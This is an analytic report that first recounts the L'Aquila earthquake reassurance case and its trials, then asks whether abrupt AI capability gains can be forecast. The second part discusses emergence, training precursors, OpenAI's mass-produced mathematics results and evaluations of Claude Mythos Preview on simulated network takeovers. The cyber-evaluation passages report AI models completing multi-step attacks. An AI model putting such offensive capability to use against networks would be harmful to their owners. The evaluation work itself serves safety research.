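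| Barberi, in the meeting | Magnitudes are very unlikely to grow within the same swarm | Forecast in words, with less support |
| Boschi, in the meeting | He would exclude that the swarm was the prelude to further events | Close to an anti-alarm |
| De Bernardinis, at the press conference | The swarm may last, but "we do not expect an increase in magnitude" | Anti-alarm |
| De Bernardinis, on television before the meeting | There is no danger, and the situation is favourable | Anti-alarm with a false reason |

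Boschi's remark about 1703 was defensible. The calculated odds were about 900 to 1 against, so "improbable" was right, and he expressly said that the event was still possible. But he did not compare the risk with that of an ordinary week.

The preoccupation with Giuliani helps to explain why. He claimed to predict earthquakes from warning signs, and the experts replied, correctly, that neither radon nor a swarm of small shocks reliably signals a large earthquake. But a signal can be far too weak to justify an alarm and still raise the probability of a large earthquake about thirtyfold. Neither Pietrucci and Ceccarelli nor Imperiale and Vanclay report that anyone at the meeting tried to estimate this increase. Barberi told the officials that the sequence "does not foretell anything", and an untrained listener could reasonably conclude that the shocks meant nothing.

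Christian Del Pinto, a seismologist with the civil protection service of neighbouring Molise, joined the meeting shortly after it started and raised no objection there. Afterwards he telephoned his superior to say that he disagreed with the experts about magnitudes. He argued that a week earlier they could have said the same thing about a swarm whose largest shock was 2.8, and then a magnitude 4 came. Nobody could know, he said, whether a 5 would come the next week. The Californian figures support him, because a 5 to 10 percent chance of an equal or larger shock within a week is rather high for "very unlikely".

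Stati, Cialente, De Bernardinis and Barberi then met the press, while Dolce and Calvi sat at the back of the room. Most of the surviving video has no sound, but in one recovered fragment De Bernardinis says he expects no increase in magnitude. Barberi, sitting next to him, had said during the meeting that an increase was very unlikely, but he did not correct the stronger claim. In an interview afterwards, Cialente said that nobody could predict earthquakes or how the swarm would develop, but added that there should be absolutely no risk to the structure of buildings. He was repeating a point of Calvi's that applied only to shocks like those felt so far, not to a large earthquake. Such shocks shake a building rapidly but hardly displace it, so they tend to damage ceilings and cornices.

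Pietrucci and Ceccarelli find nothing reassuring in the official minutes and blame the experts mainly for failing to correct the officials. But Salvatori's draft of the minutes shows that the experts had already gone part of the way towards an anti-alarm among themselves. It quotes Boschi as saying "I would exclude". When the prosecutor asked Salvatori whether she might have shortened a more cautious phrase, she insisted that she had written "exclude" only where he had said it.

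### The convictions of 2012

A lawyer acting for local people filed a criminal complaint in August 2009. Prosecutors charged the six scientists and De Bernardinis in June 2010. On 22 October 2012, after 31 hearings, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven of manslaughter and of causing injury through negligence. He sentenced each to six years in prison and held them liable, together with the state, for compensation.

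Billi considered the assessment superficial because the experts had discussed the hazard, the shocks themselves, without weighing the condition of the housing or how many people lived in it, which also determine the risk. He also found that they had given the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. In his view, the press release had made the meeting's public purpose plain to everyone who attended, so the scientists shared the department's legal duty of prevention and should have corrected its officials' errors.

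The seven were not charged with failing to predict the earthquake, but the prosecutors treated some sound seismology as evidence of guilt. They quoted Boschi's "improbable" among the culpable statements, even though he had qualified it. They also accused the experts of contradicting themselves by saying both that nobody can predict earthquakes and that any prediction lacks a scientific basis. The indictment calls this "the exact opposite", although the two statements amount to the same claim.

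### Proving causation for each victim

A misleading statement can support a manslaughter conviction only if it contributed to someone's death. The indictment named 37 of the 309 people who died and five injured survivors. The prosecutors alleged that the defendants' conduct alone had induced each of these people to stay indoors despite months of increasingly strong shocks. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, written after the appeal verdict, describes a prosecution case about 29 people who stayed inside and died.

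For each victim, the argument held only if they usually went outside after a strong shock, the reassurance had reached them through television or a relative, and it was the reason they changed their behaviour. It also required that, if they had kept to their habit that night, they would still have been outside at 3.32, two and a half hours after the last strong shock. This last condition is easier to believe of a family that had been sleeping in its car than of one that used to wait in the square for an hour.

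Relatives and survivors supplied much of this evidence. Maria Grazia Piccinini's daughter Ilaria Rambaldi, a 25-year-old student, died in a building on Via Campo di Fossa. Piccinini told ANSA, in remarks that VelvetMag (2022) reprinted, that the young people there went to bed at two in the morning because they had heard that more small shocks meant more energy released. Her account closely matches De Bernardinis's words, which made it much more useful to the prosecution than a memory of general calm in the town would have been.

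Such evidence has weaknesses. Bereaved parents may remember a broadcast as more decisive than it seemed at the time, and people may stay in bed on an early April night for ordinary reasons. A court can still accept one account and doubt another, so the same interview may be proven to have caused some deaths but not others. The appeal judges later drew such distinctions when they convicted De Bernardinis for only some of the deaths. By then they had cleared the scientists, and general testimony about what "the experts" had said could not support a conviction unless it led back to his own statements. His acquittal over a particular death therefore meant that the proof fell short for that victim, not that his statement was true or prudent.

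Even the prosecution attributed only about one in ten of the deaths to the reassurance. Imperiale and Vanclay note that the earthquake led to more than 200 legal inquiries, most of them into collapsed buildings.

### The appeal and the Supreme Court

On 10 November 2014, an appeal court of three judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Amato, 2025, *Collection of writings on the L'Aquila trial and subsequent reflections*).

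The judges disagreed with Billi on almost every point. They held that the gathering was not an official meeting of the commission, because too few members attended and the department had called it by an emergency procedure, so the scientists were only advising the department. They also held that no regulation defined a proper risk assessment, that what the scientists had said about the swarm was correct, and that the weakness of the buildings was irrelevant to the purpose of the meeting. They found no proof that the scientists knew about the press release or any plan for a public statement, and they held that only the department was responsible for informing the public. They found De Bernardinis guilty because he should have considered how an official's words would affect people.

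The timing of the interview supports the scientists' case, because De Bernardinis gave it before they met and nothing they said in the meeting could have caused it. Their own contribution was mostly to stay silent, which is punishable only where the law imposes a duty to speak. Billi found such a duty, but the appeal judges did not.

The judges' finding that the scientists knew of no public statement fits some defendants better than others. Boschi, Eva and Selvaggi testified that they had not known about the press conference and took no part in it. Barberi sat on its panel, and Dolce and Calvi were in the room. According to Imperiale and Vanclay, Barberi and Dolce each telephoned Bertolaso that night to report that the meeting had gone "as instructed". The news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that Romolo Como, the chief prosecutor at the appeal, had expected the judges to sharply reduce the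 defendants' roles and sentences, but not to acquit all six and hold only De Bernardinis responsible.

Both sides appealed again, and on 20 November 2015 the Supreme Court of Cassation upheld the result for somewhat different reasons. The judges wrote that the scientists had to give sound technical advice whether or not the meeting was official. The law required them to be diligent but did not specify what that involved beyond using the best available knowledge, and the judges were satisfied that the scientists had used it. The government and its civil protection authorities were responsible for taking precautions and informing the public.

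The Supreme Court also considered that the scientists could not have made an earthquake less likely. Imperiale and Vanclay object that this treats risk as if it were only hazard. An adviser can still affect how many people are asleep under heavy roofs when a fault moves. In reply to a related complaint, the judges had said that everyone at the meeting had known about the bad buildings for twenty years, so the scientists had no need to discuss them. That may be true of the specialists, but it is a weaker answer for the residents, who were supposed to learn something from the meeting.

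Bertolaso stood trial separately. Citing his recorded call to Stati, prosecutors accused him of arranging the meeting as a media operation to reassure people. Como asked for three years in prison. Blitz Quotidiano reported that the court fully acquitted him because the alleged offence had not occurred. De Bernardinis was the only official convicted for the reassurance, which Bertolaso, his superior, had outlined the day before.

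### The civil cases

Relatives also sued for damages, and some civil judges considered the victims' own conduct. In October 2022 a court in L'Aquila ruled on a claim by relatives of 24 people who died in the collapse on Via Campo di Fossa. It assigned 40 percent of the blame to the builder's heirs, 15 percent to each of two government ministries, and 30 percent to the victims for staying inside after the two shocks that night. Wania Della Vigna, a lawyer for other bereaved families, said that none of the many earlier damages rulings over the earthquake had blamed the dead in this way, according to VelvetMag. The city of L'Aquila then asked families to pay its legal costs, according to L'Indipendente's *L'Aquila, il Comune chiede i soldi indietro ai familiari di 27 vittime* (2023).

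The first-instance court made an award against the state in a suit over a collapsed building, but it did not find that the state's reassurance had killed anyone. Piccinini objected that the court had the story backwards, since the young people had stayed in because officials had reassured them. The judge expected residents to treat two shocks as a reason to leave home, although a senior official had told them six days earlier that such shocks were a good sign.

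Another group of families, who had lost seven students in various collapses, did sue over the reassurance. They claimed damages from the prime minister's office, which is responsible for civil protection. A court rejected their claim in 2022, and the appeal court did the same in July 2024 and ordered them to pay about 14,000 euros in costs (ANSA, 2024). The judges attributed the deaths to the students' own "incautious conduct". They also considered whether the experts had set out from the start to calm the population and play down the data (quoted in L'Indipendente, 2024), and found the commission not responsible.

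The causal test explains part of the apparent inconsistency between this outcome and De Bernardinis's conviction. According to a commentary in the online newspaper Il Sussidiario, his conviction does not prove that his words influenced these particular students. Their families had to establish that link themselves. The test does not explain why staying indoors was careless. If a swarm is too poor a guide to the next earthquake for an expert to be at fault over it, a student who stayed indoors also has a fair excuse.

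### What were the convictions for?

Many scientists took the 2012 verdict as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. In June 2010 Alan Leshner, head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had already written to Italy's president that the defendants seemed to be charged with failing to warn of an impending earthquake. About 5,200 scientists signed a petition against the indictments. Boschi wrote in a letter to *Science* that he supposed he should have foreseen the earthquake.

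Sandman and Lanard (2012), two risk-communication consultants, reject that reading in *Convicting and Maybe Imprisoning Scientists for Bad Risk Communication*. They point out that the charge concerned false reassurance, and they credit the writer David Ropeik with making most of the same argument a year earlier. Their central point also underlies the definition of an anti-alarm: "If you can't predict an earthquake, you can't predict not-an-earthquake either." They consider the experts culpable but very much doubt that the offence was manslaughter.

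Sandman and Lanard are right about what the charge says. The scientists' complaint still has some force, because the prosecutors also objected to correct statements about prediction, and because nobody would have brought a case if the week had passed quietly, even though De Bernardinis's interview would have been just as misleading. Only reassurances that are followed by disaster reach a criminal court, so a conviction can feel to advisers like a penalty for bad luck.

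Sandman and Lanard blame much of the failure on a common rule of crisis management, that experts and officials should "speak with one voice". Its supporters fear that frightened people will panic if they see experts disagree. Sandman and Lanard answer that the disagreement tends to become public anyway and then damages trust more. Journalists distrust claims of unanimity and look for another opinion, which gives fringe figures an audience because they are the only public dissenters. Experts who suppress their differences are also more likely to turn out to be wrong.

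In L'Aquila, Giuliani, a fringe figure, was the first to claim near-certainty, saying that an earthquake was coming. The authorities wanted to rebut him and ended up conveying near-certainty that one was not. Del Pinto's doubts reached only his superior and a few others. If he had raised them at the press conference, residents would have heard a seismologist say that the magnitudes might keep rising. Sandman and Lanard acknowledge, from their own experience on panels, that a member who publicly disowns a misleading summary gets little coverage and looks like a troublemaker. They would have had the panel agree on written talking points that explicitly rejected the energy theory.

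They also drafted the message they would have wanted. It tells residents that nobody can say when an earthquake will come "or when not", and that science has no grounds to call them foolish for going outside. But it begins by saying there is no scientific basis for thinking a major earthquake is much more likely after the tremors than at other times, while the estimates in the previous section all put the increase at fivefold or more. Two critics of false reassurance, writing three years later, had repeated the experts' omission, which shows how hard the task was. A better message would have given both the large relative increase and the small absolute chance, without discouraging the old custom of going outside.

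Commentators also drew opposite lessons about what scientists owe the public. Jordan argued for separating scientific advisers from the officials who make decisions, and warned that after the trial scientists were "learning to keep their mouths shut". Pietrucci and Ceccarelli find this ironic because the scientists had got into trouble by keeping quiet. They want experts to act as citizens and correct errors that only experts can recognise. De Bernardinis testified that he trusted the scientists completely and that nobody had told him anything different. Bertolaso said that he had repeated the energy theory to experts hundreds of times without hearing an objection.

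The two positions are compatible if the separation applies to decisions but not to facts. A seismologist can leave the evacuation decision to the mayor and still tell him that small shocks do not make a large one less likely. The appeal ruling gives experts little legal reason to offer such facts, because it makes the department solely responsible for informing the public.

### What changed in Italy

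Italy now has the nightly earthquake forecasts it lacked in 2009, but the public still could not see them in 2023. An official could use them to tell a town how much its danger had risen, but would have reason to hesitate before publishing the number while the legal position of scientists remains unclear.

The law itself had changed less by the time Imperiale and Vanclay wrote in 2019. They found that Italy's civil protection rules neither defined disaster risk nor prescribed a method of assessing it. Experts called in for another earthquake swarm would have had no more guidance than Barberi's panel on whether to discuss the buildings, or on who should correct an official who got the science wrong.

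## What an abrupt capability onset is and how far it can be forecast

People who talk about a sudden gain in AI capability may mean quite different events, whereas seismologists and residents in L'Aquila at least agreed on what counted as a large earthquake. A method that helps to forecast one kind of sudden gain can be useless for another.

### Five kinds of sudden change

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In a *training jump*, one checkpoint fails a task and a slightly later one succeeds. In a *generation jump*, a finished model succeeds where smaller or older models failed. In an *elicitation jump*, the model stays the same but someone finds a better way to use it. In a *late discovery*, the model could always do the task by ordinary methods, but nobody had tried. A *trend change* is a lasting change in how fast models improve, and it need not involve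 a jump on any single task.

| Kind | What changes | Where a warning might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Training jump | The model, between checkpoints | Measurements inside the model during training |
| Generation jump | The model, between sizes or releases | Results from smaller models |
| Elicitation jump | The method of using the model | More thorough testing of the same model |
| Late discovery | What people know about the model | Tests of more kinds of task |
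| Trend change | The speed of improvement | A series of results over many months |

Elicitation jumps, the gains that come from better prompts or tools, can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on a common type of memory flaw in software. The model exploited 5 percent of the flaws in the original test. When another team gave it better tools, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates "emergent capabilities" with a similar case, in which models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

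The model stayed the same in both cases, so neither is strictly an onset in the model. This makes little practical difference to a power company, since attackers gain the ability either way. But the distinction matters for forecasting, because no measurement during training could have revealed when somebody would think of better tools.

Sharpness and surprise are also separate. Sharpness is how quickly the success rate rises, which anyone with the test results can measure afterwards. Surprise depends on what people expected, and its best measure is the probability forecasters gave the outcome beforehand. A developer that tracks the right quantity may foresee a sharp onset, and even a gradual improvement can surprise people who weren't following it.

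### The dispute over emergence

Jason Wei and colleagues started the debate in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their definition therefore treats abrupt appearance and unpredictability as one property. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one of their examples, in which models could not do modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) until training used about $10^{22}$ calculations, when accuracy suddenly began to rise.

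*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts another example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1 percent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. These three points cannot show how steep the rise was, because the largest model was more than thirteen times the size of the second largest.

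In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the way a test is scored often creates the jump. If an arithmetic test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model that gets most digits right scores the same as one that gets none right. When they gave partial credit, some of the sudden gains became gradual. Krakauer and colleagues add that other studies dispute how widely this explanation applies.

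To see the arithmetic behind the reply, suppose a task has 32 steps, a model succeeds at each one independently with probability $p$, and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then $p^{32}$.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

When the success rate per step rises by a tenth, from 90 to 99 percent, the chance of finishing the whole task rises about twentyfold. A tester who recorded only whether each attempt finished would see failure for a long time and then a rapid rise in success.

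*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a real test of this length. It simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed 22 on average. That was only 38 percent more, but the model achieved full takeover in 3 of its 10 attempts.

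The simple formula does not fit these results exactly. It implies that models averaging 16 and 22 steps succeed at 95.3 and 97.6 percent of individual steps, and so should finish about 21 and 46 percent of their attempts. Both finished less often than that. Ten attempts per model are too few to rule out chance, but the steps of a real attack also differ in difficulty, and one hard step near the end can keep the completion rate at zero while the average number of steps completed rises.

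Forecasters can extrapolate from partial credit, although the network's owner loses control only when the whole attack succeeds. Extrapolation is also hard because the curve is steep, so small errors in the estimate for each step become large errors for the whole task. A forecaster who expects 95 percent success per step, plus or minus three points, has to allow for a success rate of anywhere from 7 to 52 percent on the whole task.

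### Training runs that differ only by chance

Scoring cannot explain every jump, because some appear even on a finely graded score. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a public family of small language models with 154 checkpoints from each training run. They examined ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed in their seed, the number that sets a model's random starting values.

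In one task, a model had to continue a repeating sequence. At the two largest sizes, all ten runs could do this by the end of training. At smaller sizes, some runs learned the task and others never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the point in training at which a run learned it varied with the random seed. Ten successes in ten runs don't guarantee that the next run will succeed, since a true success rate of 75 percent would produce such a streak about one time in eighteen.

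Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability that each model gave to the correct next word, a score that allows partial credit. It stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints at most 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps apart. The jump came from a change in attention, the mechanism that controls how strongly each earlier word influences the next prediction. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, the earlier model gained most of the missing performance.

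They also built an artificial task that shows more clearly why progress stays hidden. The model is given 16 digits, each 0 or 1, and has to produce 16 more. Each new digit depends on whether the sum of three particular earlier digits is odd or even, and the model has to learn which three. Getting two of them right doesn't help, because the third can always reverse the answer. The model's error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped whenever it found the right three digits for one of the outputs. The order in which it learned the outputs varied with the random seed. When the researchers steered attention towards the right digits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

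*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar split among models trained on addition and tested on longer numbers than those in their training data. At many sizes, the models formed a successful group and an unsuccessful one. A researcher who trains one model per size may therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which group each model falls into. The same uncertainty applies to any published curve based on a single run per size.

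For practical purposes, this uncertainty is aleatory. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing a single starting value by about 0.0000000001 could have as much effect as replacing all of them. Nobody can calculate the outcome of training that is so sensitive to its starting values. At most, a developer could predict what share of a small model's training runs will produce the ability, such as seven in ten. This evidence comes from narrow skills in small models, however. A broad skill such as attacking a network probably draws on many components, so some of the randomness may average out.

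### A precursor that works in small models

Once a training run has started, measurements inside the model may narrow down when a capability will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to recognise that a word has appeared before and predict the word that followed it last time. Induction depends on a simpler component that links each word to the one before it, and Howe used the formation of this component as an early sign of induction.

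Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. They acquired induction after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps, and the precursor crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15 percent of training. The runs crossed the threshold in almost the same order as they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training error ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the jump as it happened.

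Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window about 300 steps wide, and the onset fell inside it in all 15 remaining runs. Onsets came at fairly similar times across runs, so a constant guess of 6,500 steps would never have been wrong by more than 900. The precursor still narrowed the range of likely times to about a sixth of its width. Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to a wider model and to a different artificial language. The window contained 10 of 10 onsets in the wider model and 9 of 10 in the other language.

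Jordan's commission had complained that researchers seldom record how a supposed earthquake precursor behaves in periods without earthquakes. Howe created the equivalent of such periods by training models that could never acquire induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. None of them set off the alarm. But the test was easy, because without repetition the precursor component, which links each word to the previous one, had no use and did not form. Howe therefore designed a language in which this link is useful even without induction, and the precursor then gave a false alarm in all 10 of the runs that could not acquire induction.

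Howe fixed the rule by requiring a second sign before an alarm, the first faint traces of copying in the model's output. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the same 10 blocked runs, and it gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice in the runs that did acquire induction. A developer may not be able to fix a rule this way, because Howe had built the trap and knew what to look for, while ordinary training data could contain traps that nobody has noticed.

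The length of the notice also depends on the training settings. It grew by a factor of about 2.3 when Howe halved either the size of each adjustment to the model or the amount of data per step. The alarm's timing was steadier as a proportion of the time to onset. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came about 84 percent of the way to the onset, and a rule that used this proportion then succeeded on all five new runs. If the proportion held for a large model that gained an ability on day 60 of its training, the alarm would come on about day 51, and the forecast window would run from day 56 to day 69.

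### What is missing at frontier scale

Howe does not claim that the method works on frontier models, the most capable ones. Researchers already knew the precursor of induction, but they know of none for most of the abilities that cause concern. A frontier developer also trains only one model of each design, so it has neither thirty runs for setting a forecast window nor blocked runs for counting false alarms. Howe thinks developers could make blocked runs at any scale by removing whatever the ability needs from the training data. They would first have to know what that is, and they would have to recheck the alarm after any change in the training recipe that might alter the timing.

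Public models fill only part of the gap. Howe examined seven series of checkpoints from three model families, and in each the precursor formed before the ability. But the five Pythia series all gained induction between the same two checkpoints, so there were no differences in timing among them to forecast.

Developers more often look for a precursor in a model's behaviour. They test the model on tasks somewhat easier than the dangerous one and assume it will pass these first. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this can fail in two ways. The dangerous ability may follow the easier one so closely that it arrives before the next round of tests, or the two may appear together, for instance because someone finds a better way to elicit both.

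A third approach is to give smaller models extra training on a particular task, which makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Charlie Snell and colleagues used this in 2024 to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That could give a developer useful warning of a jump in ability between model generations, if it has already thought of the task. The method would not have covered the gap in the addition example, where the largest model was more than thirteen times the size of the next largest.

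### The mathematics results of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). The model had attempted about 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI itself counts 63 percent of the 372 groups as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.

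Whether this was an abrupt onset depends on how one defines the task. If the task is to make progress on a problem from the list, the model succeeded about 9 times in 100, which is far from reliable. OpenAI would also have to run an older model on the same list to show how sharply the rate had risen. It had previously announced a success rate of 45 percent, but presumably on a different selection of problems, so the two figures do not show a trend.

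The answer changes if the task is to find, without human ideas, a result that mathematicians consider interesting. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called this "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". Less than five months later there were hundreds of results. That is a short time for mathematics, and it fits the definition of an abrupt onset.

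The costs make the October results look less sudden. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that in September about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the October results cost $100 to $1,000 each. The Navier-Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) notes that the October results did not solve any of those, so the difference in cost does not show that the price collapsed within a month.

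A better comparison is August, when OpenAI solved ten open problems for about $2,000 of computing, or $200 each, according to the commentator Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. October's cost per result looks similar, but on a much larger scale. OpenAI also published all the October results on one day, so the public saw a single jump, while the company's staff may have seen steady output. The model had probably also improved, because Leech and colleagues count at least three of the October results as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

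Few people had given numerical forecasts beforehand. In July 2025, Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), listed long-term planning and a lack of training data among the probable obstacles to good autonomous research, but thought that some or all of them might soon be overcome. That autumn, a reporter for the science magazine Quanta began an article expecting AI to have a limited effect on mathematics, and was surprised by the evidence within months. As late as August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) reported that leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices that same month to discuss what would be left for people to do if AI overtook them. The events of October must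 have surprised some of these people much more than others, but nobody can score their forecasts because they gave opinions without probabilities.

### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview's gains look sharp or gradual depending on the test. According to hugobowne's *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 51, 67 and 83 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software. Each gain was 16 points. On Cybench, a collection of competition tasks, Mythos Preview showed no gain because Opus 4.6 already had a perfect score. The 32-step attack was the only one of the three tests where Mythos Preview succeeded and earlier models never had.

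In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measure the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack, and Epoch AI considers the jump in this ability real. Mythos Preview could often use a flaw to run code of its choice on the target, which earlier models could rarely do.

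The evidence of an abrupt gain is weaker for finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations and found 142 percent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software with Mythos Preview, so they may just have searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, the model found one minor flaw. The startup AISLE reported that even some small public models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Much of the rise may therefore have come from flaws that earlier models could have found.

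Mythos Preview also improved after its announcement. When first tested, it did not complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and raised the model's score on the 32-step attack from 3 to 6. Cooling Tower resembles the invented control-system test from earlier in this report, except that nobody defends the simulated network. Three in ten is still below that test's standard of eight in ten. But anyone who took the first result as proof that the model could not complete Cooling Tower would have issued an anti-alarm that the newer checkpoint proved wrong.

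The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the 32-step attack. The institute thinks such skills increasingly arise as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a model can gain them without its developer intending it, and the developer would miss them if it tested only for what it had trained the model to do.

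### Smoother trends and the forecasters' record

Measures that combine many tasks tend to rise more steadily, because the onsets on individual tasks come at different times. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete, in hours of human work. The AI Security Institute calculates from METR's results that this length has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview, which broke the trend in cyber attacks, shortens the doubling time only to 4.0 months.

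The trend on the institute's own cyber tasks has been less stable. In November 2025, the institute estimated that task length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute cannot yet tell whether the trend has changed or these two models are unusual, partly because its tasks have become too easy. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt.

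The same dispute surrounds Epoch AI's general index, which combines tests from many fields. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's usual progress in two months, but says the gain may be temporary if it came from training an unusually large model. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports a counterargument from the writer Ramez Naam, who thinks Anthropic had been well behind OpenAI and moved narrowly ahead, which would mean the industry's overall trend did not change. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes Naam's analysis.

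Forecasters have a mixed record on such measures. In a 2022 tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent to the scores that AI later reached on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, respectively, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Specialists gave 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. All three errors went in the same direction, but one underlying advance probably caused them all, so they are weaker evidence than three independent errors would be.

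Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score had been 2 percent until a single OpenAI model raised it to 24. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40 percent and the result was 40.7, so the longer-range forecast was accurate despite that sharp jump. On Cybench, the median forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82. Some forecasters had judged the tasks hard without extrapolating from earlier scores.

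Respondents to the same survey also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings for its models during the year, which is closer to a hazard forecast. The median estimates were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up. Three outcomes are too few to judge calibration, and they depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as on what its models could do. Respondents also gave a 40 percent chance that the rating for persuasion would rise, but OpenAI dropped that category in April, so that forecast could not be checked.

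## Whether earthquake practice can be applied to AI

The case for describing AI onsets the way seismologists describe earthquakes rests on six premises:

1. Nobody can time a single onset.
2. The rate of onsets varies with things that people can observe.
3. The record is long enough to estimate that rate.
4. The forecaster does not control the event.
5. People notice the event when it happens.
6. The audience can act on a probability.

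Forecasters would have little need of probabilities if they could time single onsets, because they could issue alarms instead, and they would only have to publish one probability if the rate never varied. The other premises determine whether anyone can calculate the probability, trust the publisher, check the result and use it. All six premises hold fairly well for moderate earthquakes, though the record of very large ones is short.

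### Timing a single onset

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who first foresaw nuclear chain reactions, warned the US government about nuclear weapons, but he could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this example and lists AI forecasts that went wrong. Forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated arrival of the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2033 in two years.

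The website argues for urgent action, so its choice of examples is one-sided, and forecasters predicted several 2025 test scores more accurately. But those were scores on existing tests. Howe's precursor narrowed down when a new ability would appear only in very small models, so the premise that sudden gains cannot be forecast still holds for frontier models.

### Whether the rate varies with anything observable

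The best evidence of a change in the rate of AI progress concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

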